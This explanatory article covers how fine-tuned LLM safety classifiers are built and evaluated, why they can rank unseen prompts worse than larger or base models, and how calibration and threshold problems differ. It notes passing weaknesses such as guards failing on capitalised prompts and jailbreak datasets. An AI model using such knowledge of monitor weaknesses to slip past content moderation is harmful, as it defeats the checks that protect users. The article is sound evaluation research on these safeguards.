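# Why fine-tuned safety classifiers can do worse on unseen data, and how this differs from fine-tuning that erodes a chat model's alignment

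## What a safety classifier is and what fine-tuning changes in it

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels messages to or from a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Other software then blocks those labeled unsafe. Most current guard models are fine-tuned language models. To make one, a developer takes a language model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it further on a much smaller set of prompts or answers labeled for safety. Fine-tuning usually improves the classifier on new examples of the same kind, but it can make the classifier worse at labeling other kinds of text.

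### Where a guard sits

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, distinguish two tasks. A guard placed before the chat model estimates p(Y | X), the probability of a label Y given only the user's prompt X. A guard placed after it estimates p(Y | X, R), the probability of a label for the chat model's answer R, with the prompt as context. Many systems run both checks, and the second still works when a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a chat model's refusals) has already succeeded.

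A prompt and its answer can get different labels. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's guard of that name, gives the example of a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, which a chatbot answers with unsafe advice to steal one from a zoo. The reverse is also common, since a refusal is a safe answer to an unsafe prompt. Llama Guard classifies both prompts and answers with the same weights, and only the wording of its instructions changes. A guard can also check an answer while it is still being written. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a variant that scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears.

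### Three forms of guard

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers called the hidden state, written h here. In an encoder, a token's hidden state can depend on the tokens before and after it. In a decoder, the design behind chat models, it can depend only on the tokens before it, which lets the model predict the next token. Guards differ in how they compute a verdict from h.

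Some safety classifiers have a classification head, a small new layer with one output per class. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, puts such heads on an encoder with 395 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, in a network). The same design works on a decoder. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, attach a head to the chat model that the guard monitors, so the two share most of their weights.

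Other classifiers generate a verdict word. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, and after "unsafe" it lists the rules the text breaks. The models in Google's *ShieldGemma* paper (2024) answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text violates a stated policy. These classifiers need no new layer because the model already has an output layer for predicting words.

A third group of guards writes a reason along with the verdict. If the reason comes first, it can, at least in principle, change the verdict. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) puts the reason after the verdict, so the reason can affect the verdict only during training, by changing the weights. Written reasons are still uncommon. Of the 18 guards that *TRACE* (2026) compares, three produce explanations.

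### One training step with a classification head

Suppose the training set contains a prompt labelled unsafe. The head multiplies h by two rows of weights, w_unsafe and w_safe, and gets two numbers, the logits z_unsafe and z_safe. (Many heads insert another layer first, which changes nothing essential.) The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

p_unsafe = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

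The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so for this prompt

L = −log p_unsafe

If a classifier gives an example labeled unsafe logits of 0.4 for unsafe and 1.2 for safe, then p_unsafe is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. For cross-entropy, the gradient on each logit is the prediction minus the target. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) uses this formula as a starting point. In this example, the gradient is 0.31 − 1 = −0.69 for unsafe and 0.69 − 0 = +0.69 for safe. Training moves against the gradient, so the step raises the unsafe logit and lowers the safe one. If the model had already given the right label a probability of 99%, the gradient on each logit would have had a magnitude of 0.01.

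Training can change the logits only by changing weights, and the error does this in two ways, both of which *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) writes out for a linearised version of the loss. In the head, it moves w_unsafe towards h and w_safe away from it. Deeper in the network, it changes weights so that h moves in the direction w_unsafe − w_safe. Changing the head only moves the boundary between the classes, while changing the deeper weights alters the features themselves, including those of every other prompt that passes through those weights.

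How much does a different prompt move? Write s for the unsafe score, z_unsafe − z_safe. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a general formula for the effect of training on one prompt, x, upon the prediction for another, x′. With two classes it reduces, for a small step, to

change in s(x′) ≈ η · (y − p) · ∇s(x′)·∇s(x)

where η is the learning rate (the size of the step), y is 1 if the label of x is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and p is the model's current probability that x is unsafe. The last factor is the dot product of two gradients, each of which records how a prompt's score depends on every trainable weight. It is large when the scores of the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way.

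A classifier generalises because a training step on one prompt also changes the scores of prompts that the model processes in a similar way. A step on a request for bomb-making instructions should raise the score of other requests about explosives, including ones not in the training set. But if the model processes "how do I kill a Python process" in a similar way to a request about killing a person, training on that request also raises the score of the programming question. The loss is computed only on the training prompts, so no later step corrects this mistake unless those prompts include the programming question or something like it.

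### One training step with a verdict word

For a generated verdict, the developer wraps the prompt in a fixed text that ends in a cue such as "VERDICT:" and trains the model to continue with the right word. The loss is again cross-entropy, summed over the tokens of the target:

L = −Σ_t log p(v_t | x, v_1, …, v_{t−1})

Here v_1 is the verdict word, and x is the prompt with its wrapping. The prompt's tokens don't count toward the loss. In Alderete and colleagues' experiments, the target has two tokens, the verdict word and an end-of-text marker.

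The gradient is still prediction minus target, but it now has an entry for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Before fine-tuning, a decoder might give "unsafe" a probability of 0.02, "safe" 0.03, and all other tokens a combined 0.95. If the correct label is "unsafe", the gradient is −0.98 on "unsafe", +0.03 on "safe" and +0.95 in total on the rest. Much of the early training therefore teaches the model to answer with one of the two labels, which has little to do with recognizing harm. A classification head avoids this because it has only two outputs, but it has to learn its weights from a random start.

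Adding a reason to the verdict changes only the length of the target. In the same experiments, an average of 37 tokens per row then count toward the loss, compared with two for the verdict alone, and nearly all of the 37 are part of the explanation. A larger language model wrote these explanations after seeing the human label.

### Reading a score from the logits

A head gives the unsafe score s directly. For a verdict word, one takes the logits of the two label tokens at the position where the verdict belongs and ignores the other 50,000. Liu and colleagues then rescale the two so that their probabilities sum to one, which comes to the same thing as

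p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

In the example above, this gives 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.03) = 0.4, and s is about −0.41. Some developers calculate the score slightly differently. IBM's guard, described in *Granite Guardian* (2024), adds up the probabilities of all likely tokens that contain "yes" or "no", so that variants with a capital letter or an extra space are counted too. *ShieldGemma* divides the log-likelihoods by a constant, called the temperature, which makes the resulting probabilities more or less extreme.

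A classifier reaches its verdict by comparing a score with a threshold. Researchers can evaluate how well the scores rank prompts separately from the choice of threshold. They most often use AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. If an operator keeps only the generated word ("safe" or "unsafe") and discards the logits, the only ranking left places every prompt the classifier called unsafe above every prompt it called safe.

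### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

So far "the weights" has meant whichever weights training may change. In full fine-tuning that is all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, because storing a separate full copy of a very large model for each task is expensive. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes with

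W + (scale) · BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number such as 16. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix with r = 16, that means training 32,768 numbers instead of the just over a million that full fine-tuning would train. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins. Hu and colleagues set the scale to α/r, where α is a constant the developer picks. Alderete and colleagues use a later variant, α/√r, which gives 16 instead of 4 when α = 64 and r = 16. Their adapters have about 8 million trainable numbers, compared with 396 million for full fine-tuning of the same model.

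A new classification head in a guard has no pretrained weights to preserve, so developers usually train it in full, whichever method they use for the rest of the model. For guards that output a verdict word, Alderete and colleagues keep the output layer frozen under LoRA, so the adapter can change the verdict only by changing the hidden state that goes into that layer.

LoRA leaves the old weights W unchanged, but it doesn't preserve the old model's behaviour while the adapter is on. Every input passes through the sum W + (scale)BA, so the features can move just as they can in full fine-tuning, though the change to each matrix has to be of low rank. Turning the adapter off restores the original model. Elesedy and colleagues use this to run one network in two roles, with the adapter on for guarding and off for chatting.

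### Three meanings of "base model"

A claim that fine-tuning made a guard worse needs a point of comparison. That is usually the guard's base model, but papers use "base model" to mean three different things.

"Base model" may mean a raw pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard on one, Llama2-7b. It may also mean an instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further to follow requests and can therefore classify text when asked. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) call one such model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their base in *Aegis2.0*, and ShieldGemma and the generative version of Qwen3Guard also start from instruction-tuned models. Or it may mean an existing guard that someone tunes again. Elesedy and colleagues' comparison includes a Llama Guard 2 trained further on a new set of safety labels, and *When Safety Geometry Collapses*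 (2026) tunes three finished guards on 2,000 general instruction-following examples unrelated to safety labelling.

The significance of the claim "worse than its base" depends on the base model. A raw encoder with a new classification head gives arbitrary scores because the head's weights are random. The encoder may well hold useful features, but the random head doesn't read them out, so there is hardly any classification ability to lose. A prompted instruction-tuned model can already recognize harm to some degree because of its pretraining and refusal training, and fine-tuning may damage that ability. An existing guard model has even more ability to lose because it has already been trained as a safety classifier.

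Alderete and colleagues compare their fine-tuned 400-million-parameter classifiers with a prompted 8-billion-parameter model from another family. This comparison is sensible for someone choosing a guard, but it can't by itself show that fine-tuning made anything worse, because the small classifiers were not trained from the larger model. Showing that would require comparing models that share a starting point.

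### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

Data are in-distribution for a guard if they come from the same source as its fine-tuning data and were labelled by the same rules. They are out-of-distribution if the source, style, language, type of harm or labelling policy differs. Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat show how much can differ at once.

Aegis 2.0 is a collection of 34,248 samples, some of them prompts alone and others prompts with answers. Ghosh and colleagues took the prompts from earlier safety datasets, including a collection of jailbreaks and a list of questions a chatbot should decline. Twelve annotators labelled them using 12 core hazard categories, and the team later sorted the annotators' free-text notes into 9 finer categories, including copyright, malware and unauthorised advice. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses 10,166 opening messages that people sent to the public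 demo of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023. An automatic filter first set aside messages that were almost certainly harmless, and four researchers then labelled the rest as toxic or not, using definitions borrowed from earlier work on undesired content.

A guard tuned on Aegis 2.0 and tested on ToxicChat is therefore trained on prompts collected for their risk and tested on ordinary traffic. About 59% of the Aegis training rows that Alderete and colleagues used are unsafe, while about 7% of ToxicChat is toxic. The two datasets also define their labels differently, so a request for unauthorised advice may break a rule in Aegis without counting as toxic in ToxicChat. Any of these differences could cause a drop in performance between the two.

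A held-out test set, even an in-distribution one, should contain new prompts. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows in the published Aegis files repeated a prompt from the training set, and they removed those rows before scoring. Whether a dataset is in-distribution or out-of-distribution depends on the data used to tune the guard. For example, if a guard is tuned on the training half of ToxicChat, the other half is in-distribution for that guard.

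Fine-tuning a guard model on safety labels can raise its score on in-distribution prompts but make it rank out-of-distribution prompts less accurately than its base model did. Huang and colleagues note that fine-tuning a chat model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can undo that training, even when the new data are harmless.

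## Telling a worse ranking from a misplaced threshold

A fine-tuned guard can make more mistakes than its base model on unseen prompts without ranking those prompts any worse. The extra mistakes have three possible causes.

One possible cause of worse results on new data is a misplaced threshold. The guard still scores unsafe prompts above safe ones, but nearly all the scores fall on the same side of 0.5. Another is miscalibration, where the guard's probabilities don't match the observed frequencies. Of the prompts it gives a 90% chance of being unsafe, perhaps only 60% are. This matters most when software acts on the probability itself, for example by blocking everything above 95% and sending anything between 30% and 95% to a human reviewer. The third is a worse ranking, where the guard scores safe prompts above unsafe ones more often than it did on familiar data.

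An operator can fix a misplaced threshold by moving it, and can often reduce miscalibration by passing every score through an increasing function. Neither change alters the order of the scores, so neither can fix a worse ranking. If a question about killing a Python process scores higher than a request for help with a murder, every threshold that catches the request also flags the question.

### Metrics at one threshold

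Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that a guard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe prompts that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe prompts that the guard lets through. Recall and the false positive rate each depend on only one class, so making unsafe prompts rarer doesn't change them or balanced accuracy, but it does change plain accuracy. As Alderete and colleagues point out, a guard that called every ToxicChat prompt safe would have 92.7% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

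Precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are unsafe, also depends on class balance. If π is the proportion of unsafe prompts in the dataset, then

precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · false positive rate)

A guard with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% would have a precision of 90% on a test set where 52.8% of prompts are unsafe, as in Alderete and colleagues' version of Aegis 2.0, but only 39% on one where 7.3% are, as in ToxicChat. Papers on guards often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which in this example falls from 0.85 to 0.52 even though the guard separates safe and unsafe prompts equally well in both cases. A drop in F1 between datasets is therefore weak evidence of damage, though one can still compare the F1 of two guards on the same dataset.

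### Metrics of ranking

Lowering the threshold step by step raises both recall and the false positive rate. The ROC curve plots one against the other, and AUROC is the area under it. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write it as

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

where t is the score of a randomly drawn unsafe item and FPR(t) is the false positive rate with the threshold at t. Random scores give 0.5 whatever the class balance.

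AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For random scores it equals the proportion of unsafe items, so a value of 0.5 would be worthless on an evenly split dataset and well above chance on ToxicChat. In the same notation,

AUPRC = 1 − P(safe) · E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

The divisor is the share of all items that score above t. It is small when t is high, so false positives near the top of the ranking lower AUPRC more. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting the order of two adjacent items raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more if their scores are high.

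Researchers disagree about which metric to use when one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead in such cases. A false positive rate of 2% looks excellent, but if only one prompt in a thousand is unsafe, nearly every flag is a false alarm. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC curve doesn't obscure this, since anyone who knows the class ratio can calculate precision from a point on it. They simulated classifiers of fixed skill with 1, 9 or 99 negatives per positive. The median AUROC stayed constant, while AUPRC changed drastically, even after they subtracted the chance level or divided by it.

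AUROC is the better default for checking whether fine-tuning damaged a ranking, because safety datasets differ so much in class balance. But two guards whose ROC curves cross can have the same AUROC and still differ at the far left of the curve, which is the part that matters to an operator who tolerates false alarms on only 1% of safe prompts. Richardson and colleagues recommend a partial AUROC in such cases, calculated only up to a chosen false positive rate.

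### A worked example

Suppose a base model and the guard tuned from it both score seven unseen prompts, three unsafe and four safe.

| | Base | Tuned guard |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the unsafe prompts | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.95, 0.70, 0.30 |
| Scores of the safe prompts | 0.25, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 |
| AUROC | 11/12 = 0.92 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| AUPRC | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy at threshold 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
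| Best balanced accuracy at any threshold | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Safe prompts flagged when catching all three unsafe ones | 1 | 2 |

There are 12 ways to pair an unsafe prompt with a safe one. The base model ranks 11 of these pairs correctly and misorders one, scoring the unsafe prompt 0.20 and the safe one 0.25. The tuned guard scores two safe prompts 0.90 and 0.80, both above two of the unsafe prompts, so it misorders four pairs.

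At a threshold of 0.5, the tuned guard still looks better than the base. The base flags nothing, so its recall and false positive rate are both zero and its balanced accuracy is 0.50. The tuned guard flags two of the three unsafe prompts and two of the four safe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.58. But lowering the base's threshold to 0.15 raises its balanced accuracy to 0.88, which the tuned guard can't reach at any threshold.

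The base model's mean predicted probability is 0.19 and the tuned guard's is 0.56, while the actual proportion of unsafe prompts is 0.43. So the base model ranks prompts better but has the worse threshold and, by this crude measure, the worse calibration.

AUPRC also depends on class balance. If each safe prompt in the example appeared ten times, both AUROCs would stay the same, but AUPRC would fall to 0.74 for the base guard and 0.41 for the tuned one.

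Released guards show similar gaps between ranking and verdicts. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured AUPRC and F1 at a threshold of 0.5 for 13 guards, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. On SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot answers, the smallest ShieldGemma model had an AUPRC of 90.9% but an F1 of 26.2%. About half of these answers are unsafe, so such a low F1 means most of the unsafe ones scored below 0.5, even though they generally scored above the safe ones. A lower threshold would recover much of the loss. On ToxicChat, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had a higher AUPRC than LLaDA-Guard (90.5% versus 84.5%) but a lower F1 (69.0% versus 77.6%).

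### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts a guard's verdicts into bins by confidence, meaning the probability the guard gave to the label it chose. Then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b of the N verdicts are in bin b, acc(b) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. If a bin's verdicts have an average confidence of 95% and 80% of them are correct, the gap for that bin is 15 percentage points.

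A low ECE doesn't mean a guard is useful. A guard that gave every ToxicChat prompt a 7.3% chance of being unsafe would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. ECE also depends on class balance. Suppose half of the prompts scored 0.5 are unsafe when the two classes are equally common. If only 7% of traffic is unsafe and nothing else changes, only 7% of the prompts scored 0.5 are unsafe. The ranking is as good as before, and subtracting a constant from every log-odds score would restore calibration.

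The most common fix is temperature scaling, which fits the temperature (the constant that divides the logits) to labelled examples. Changing the temperature doesn't move any probability across 0.5, so the verdicts at that threshold stay the same, and so does the AUROC. Temperature scaling couldn't have corrected the base model in the worked example, because that model needed a shift instead.

In *VERDICT* (2026), a paper about a visual data-extraction system, temperature scaling fitted on 100 labelled items from the new data source lowered ECE in all eight out-of-distribution settings. ECE was still 0.069 to 0.354, compared with 0.026 to 0.053 in-distribution, and AUROC didn't change. The paper adds that anyone with those 100 labels could have obtained the same verdicts by picking a new threshold instead.

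### Guards before and after tuning

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine released guards on 12 datasets. Even the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for answers (MD-Judge). The guards tended to be overconfident, and several made most of their predictions on one test set with confidence above 90%. On prompts rewritten as jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, so a guard can classify well even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

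Repairs that used no labels from the target dataset gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others. This lowered Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts from 28.5% to 26.3%, but raised MD-Judge's average ECE on answers from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried contextual calibration, which divides each label's probability by the probability the guard gives that label on a blank input. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction pushes all its scores towards unsafe. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on the harmful requests in the HarmBench dataset, but rose from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where most prompts are harmless.

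All these measurements were taken on finished guards, so they can't show whether fine-tuning caused the miscalibration. Research on general language models suggests that it can. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning made models' stated confidence less accurate on a question-answering test, and in one case it raised the Brier score (the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness) by 14.7 points. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that calibration can change considerably after one extra pass through the training data.

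Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest before-and-after comparison for guards in *UNIGUARD*. They tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, each written in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar log formats or safety policies, the base model's ECE averaged 43%. Tuning with only the ordinary classification loss reduced it to 33%, and the full method reduced it to 8%. The full method includes a loss that compares the guard's confidence on one version of a case with the probability it gives the correct label on the other versions, and penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. Replacing that loss with temperature scaling gave 18%. On eight tests of ordinary prompts and answers, ECE barely changed from the base model's.

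Much of this improvement probably came from better verdicts. The base model's F1 was only 4% and 10% on two of the unfamiliar benchmarks, and a guard that confidently calls nearly everything safe will have a high ECE wherever unsafe cases are common. The paper's main metrics, F1 and ECE, also don't measure ranking quality separately.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025) also found in *Guarding the Meaning* that further tuning can improve calibration. Without new human labels, they trained six released guards to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer, and ECE fell by up to 40%. Before this training, one guard scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as 98% safe and a differently worded refusal as 41% safe. The simplest version, which used the paraphrases' average score as the target, also made verdicts more consistent, but partly by pushing all scores towards safe, and accuracy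 fell. Verdicts at a fixed threshold can therefore become more consistent just because the scores have moved away from it.

So fine-tuning can improve or worsen calibration, and calibration is a poor predictor of ranking quality. In Lek and colleagues' comparison, the largest Qwen3Guard had the highest average AUPRC, at 94.1% against 87.3% for Llama Guard 3, but its calibration error (ECE) was also higher, at 13.8% against 9.5%.

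Extreme overconfidence can also harm the ranking, because it pushes scores together and no monotone adjustment can separate equal scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. A single temperature cut the label-only guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of inputs a score of almost exactly 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when false positives were limited to 1%.

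### A fair before-and-after test

A researcher can test whether fine-tuning damaged a guard's ranking by scoring the same unseen items with the tuned guard and its base model. Both models should read the same amount of each item. In Alderete and colleagues' experiments, models with a classification head read up to 256 tokens of a prompt, and models that generated a verdict read up to 128. About 81% of the harmful adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection of synthetic prompts, are longer than 128 tokens, so comparing the two formats on that dataset partly measures how much text each model read.

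Both models also need a graded score. If the researcher keeps only the base model's one-word verdict, the base model's AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, which gives a tuned guard with a full range of scores an unfair advantage. The researcher can avoid this by computing the base model's score from the logits of its two label words.

A base model with fixed weights needs only one run, but the researcher should train the tuned guard several times with different random seeds, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Results can vary far more between seeds on unseen data. For Alderete and colleagues' fully fine-tuned encoder, the standard deviation across 15 seeds was 0.4 percentage points for in-distribution balanced accuracy, but 8.8 points for over-flagging on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. A single run could easily have given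 a misleading over-flagging rate.

The test items are also a sample. An unusually hard sample tends to lower both models' results, so the confidence interval should be for the difference between them. A paired bootstrap can produce this interval. Each draw picks unsafe items, safe items and seeds at random with replacement, and the difference between the two models' AUROCs is computed on that draw. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Separate intervals for the two models can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero.

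A wide interval can include zero even when the ranking has worsened, so an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the ranking survived. The researcher should decide in advance how large a loss would matter. Alderete and colleagues set a margin of 2 percentage points before their runs, and called two training methods equivalent only if a 90% interval for the difference lay entirely within that margin.

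AUROC needs no threshold, but testing how a guard would perform in use requires one. The researcher should set each model's threshold by the same rule, such as a 5% false positive rate on in-distribution validation data, and keep it fixed on the unseen data. Choosing it on the unseen data would hide the misplaced threshold that an operator without labels would face. Lek and colleagues instead used 0.5 for every guard, because operators often don't know what proportion of their traffic is unsafe. That is reasonable for testing guards as released, but it would be unfair to a base model like the one in the worked example.

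Comparing models at equal recall uses the labels of the unseen data, but only for diagnosis. The researcher sets each model's threshold so that all the models catch the same share of unsafe items, then compares their false positive rates. Alderete and colleagues did this with their four classifiers with heads and the prompted 8-billion-parameter model. On WildJailbreak, the classifiers flagged 20% to 50% of the benign prompts and the prompted model flagged 4.9%, so moving the classifiers' thresholds wouldn't have removed the difference.

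On ToxicChat, the result depended on how they treated the larger model's answers without a verdict. When they counted these as errors, the larger model flagged 6.9% of benign prompts and the best classifier 4.4%. When they left those prompts out and matched recall again, the larger model flagged 3.9% and the classifier 6.4%.

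## What comparisons of tuned and untuned classifiers have found

Researchers have compared fine-tuned guards with untuned models in two ways. In a before-and-after comparison, they score a guard and its own base model on the same unseen data. In a cross-model comparison, they compare the guard with a different model, usually a larger one that is prompted to classify but not trained on the task. Only a before-and-after comparison can show that tuning itself did harm.

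The most detailed measurements of how well classifiers rank unseen prompts come from comparisons between different models. Fewer studies compare a guard with its own base model, and those tend to report F1 or recall at one threshold. None of the studies described below gives AUROC or AUPRC for both a guard and its base on unseen safety data, so there is only indirect evidence that tuning on safety labels can make a guard rank unseen prompts worse than its base did.

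### Small tuned classifiers and a larger prompted model

Alderete and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and included a larger prompted model for reference. They fine-tuned the Ettin encoder and decoder, which have 400 million parameters each and were pretrained on the same text with the same recipe. The encoder had a classification head. The decoder had three designs, in which it used a classification head, generated a verdict, or generated a verdict followed by a written reason. They trained each of the four designs with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which made eight classifiers. Each classifier made one pass through the same 29,095 Aegis 2.0 prompts in batches of 16. They repeated the training with 15 random seeds, or nine for the two classifiers that wrote reasons.

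The larger model is Mistral's Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. It received instructions for the task but no training on it.

On 1,709 held-out Aegis prompts, all eight classifiers had higher balanced accuracy (78.0% to 84.6%) than the larger model's written verdicts (76.8%). Most of these leads were small relative to the uncertainty. Among the four classifiers with heads, only the fully fine-tuned encoder's 7.8-point lead was large enough to count as established under the rule Alderete and colleagues had set in advance.

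The order reversed on WildJailbreak's synthetic prompts, where the larger model scored 77.7% and the trained classifiers scored 54.5% to 69.6%. On ToxicChat, the larger model scored 80.2%, within the classifiers' range of 75.4% to 86.3%.

The widest gap was in over-flagging. The trained classifiers flagged between 27% and 66% of OR-Bench's 15,000 harmless but harmful-looking prompts, while the larger model flagged 2% to 3%, depending on how it gave its verdict. The larger model also caught about 95% of OR-Bench's 655 toxic prompts, compared with 72% to 93% for the classifiers with heads, so leniency alone doesn't explain its low rate of over-flagging.

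A misplaced threshold could in principle explain all of this. To check, Alderete and colleagues calculated AUROC for the four classifiers with heads and for the larger model, using the logits of its two label words for the latter. The values below for the small classifiers are calculated from the differences they report.

| AUROC | Aegis 2.0 (in-distribution) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench |
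|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted 8B model | 0.862 | 0.903 | 0.951 | 0.994 |
| Encoder, full fine-tuning | 0.927 | 0.773 | 0.925 | 0.918 |
| Encoder, LoRA | 0.915 | 0.707 | 0.899 | 0.869 |
| Decoder, full fine-tuning | 0.896 | 0.597 | 0.863 | 0.664 |
| Decoder, LoRA | 0.871 | 0.560 | 0.835 | 0.653 |

On Aegis, three of the four classifiers rank prompts better than the larger model, by 0.034 to 0.065, and the fourth, the LoRA decoder, does about as well as the larger model. On the other three datasets, all four rank prompts worse, by 0.026 to 0.343, and the decoders do little better than chance on WildJailbreak. Changing a classifier's threshold can't fix poor ranking. When Alderete and colleagues set each classifier's threshold on OR-Bench to match the larger model's recall, the classifiers flagged 30% to 87% of the harmless prompts.

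Results differed on a fourth dataset of 15,140 prompts from online forums, labeled by whether each one is a jailbreak template, regardless of what it asks for. The small classifiers ranked these prompts as well as the larger model or slightly better (0.82 to 0.83, against 0.81), perhaps because their weakness is specific to judging harm. But about a third of the forum prompts also appear in the Aegis training data, so this dataset is a poor test of unseen prompts.

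The small classifiers were also sensitive to capitalization, which doesn't change a prompt's meaning. Writing the Aegis test prompts in capital letters lowered every trained classifier's balanced accuracy by 8 to 23 points.

Alderete and colleagues point out that several features of the comparison favour the larger model. It is about twenty times the size of the Ettin models and comes from another family. It may also have seen the test datasets during pretraining, since all of them are public. Two of the three datasets with safety labels are synthetic, so they may not represent real traffic. The wording of the larger model's instructions also adds some uncertainty, but probably only enough to put the smallest gap in doubt, which is the fully fine-tuned encoder's gap on ToxicChat.

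### The same classifiers before training

Alderete and colleagues also scored the untrained encoder and decoder, by checking whether each model gave the higher probability to the word "safe" or "unsafe". Balanced accuracy on Aegis, WildJailbreak and ToxicChat was between 43% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Every trained classifier did better than its untrained version on all three datasets. On WildJailbreak, the fully fine-tuned encoder rose from 50.6% to 69.6%, and the weakest decoder from 47.0% to 54.5%. By this measure tuning helped on unseen data, though the results were still far below the larger model's.

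The untrained encoder flagged 1.5% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and 1.2% of the toxic ones. After full fine-tuning, it flagged 27.1% of the harmless prompts and 92.7% of the toxic ones. Over-flagging alone would make the untrained encoder look better, but it rarely flagged harmless prompts because it called almost everything safe.

The untrained encoder's balanced accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it ranked prompts, and Alderete and colleagues give no AUROC for the untrained models. The untrained encoder had no safety training, and its predictions were read from two words it had never learned to use as labels. It is unlikely to have ranked WildJailbreak prompts better than the tuned encoder, which had an AUROC of 0.773, but the published figures don't rule this out.

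The encoder and decoder had the same pretraining text, safety labels and number of training steps, but with full fine-tuning, the encoder's AUROC on WildJailbreak is 0.18 higher than the decoder's. So a large part of a tuned guard's performance on unseen prompts depends on the pretrained model and how it processes text.

The four classifiers with heads also come in the same order, from best to worst at ranking prompts, on all four datasets in the table. If fitting Aegis more closely made a classifier worse on other data, we would expect the order to change on at least one of the others. Four classifiers are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern fits a difference in overall ability better than a trade-off between Aegis and other data.

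### An earlier comparison between guards

In 2024, Elesedy and colleagues found that a guard that outperforms others on data like its training data may not do so on other data. They trained guards on BeaverTails-30k, about 30,000 pairs of questions and chatbot answers that crowdworkers labelled for harm. Each guard shared the weights of one of three Llama chat models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They compared these guards with two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard of that generation.

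On BeaverTails, the new guards had an AUPRC of 0.94 to 0.95, against 0.88 and 0.89 for Llama Guard 3. On OpenAI Moderation, a set of 1,680 prompts that OpenAI labelled under its own rules, the new guards scored lower than Llama Guard 3, with 0.85 to 0.86 against 0.88 and 0.94. Both did badly on ToxicChat, where the new guards scored 0.30 to 0.40 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.17 and 0.32.

These figures don show how much ranking declined from one dataset to the next, because AUPRC depends on class balance. Random scores would get about 0.07 on ToxicChat and about 0.6 on OpenAI Moderation, the latter estimated from the precision, recall and false positive rates that Elesedy and colleagues report for Llama Guard 3. The input format may also have hurt the ToxicChat results. The guards read each user message together with the chatbot's answer, but the labels describe only the message, and many of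 the answers were refusals. When Elesedy and colleagues scored the messages alone, the results improved only slightly.

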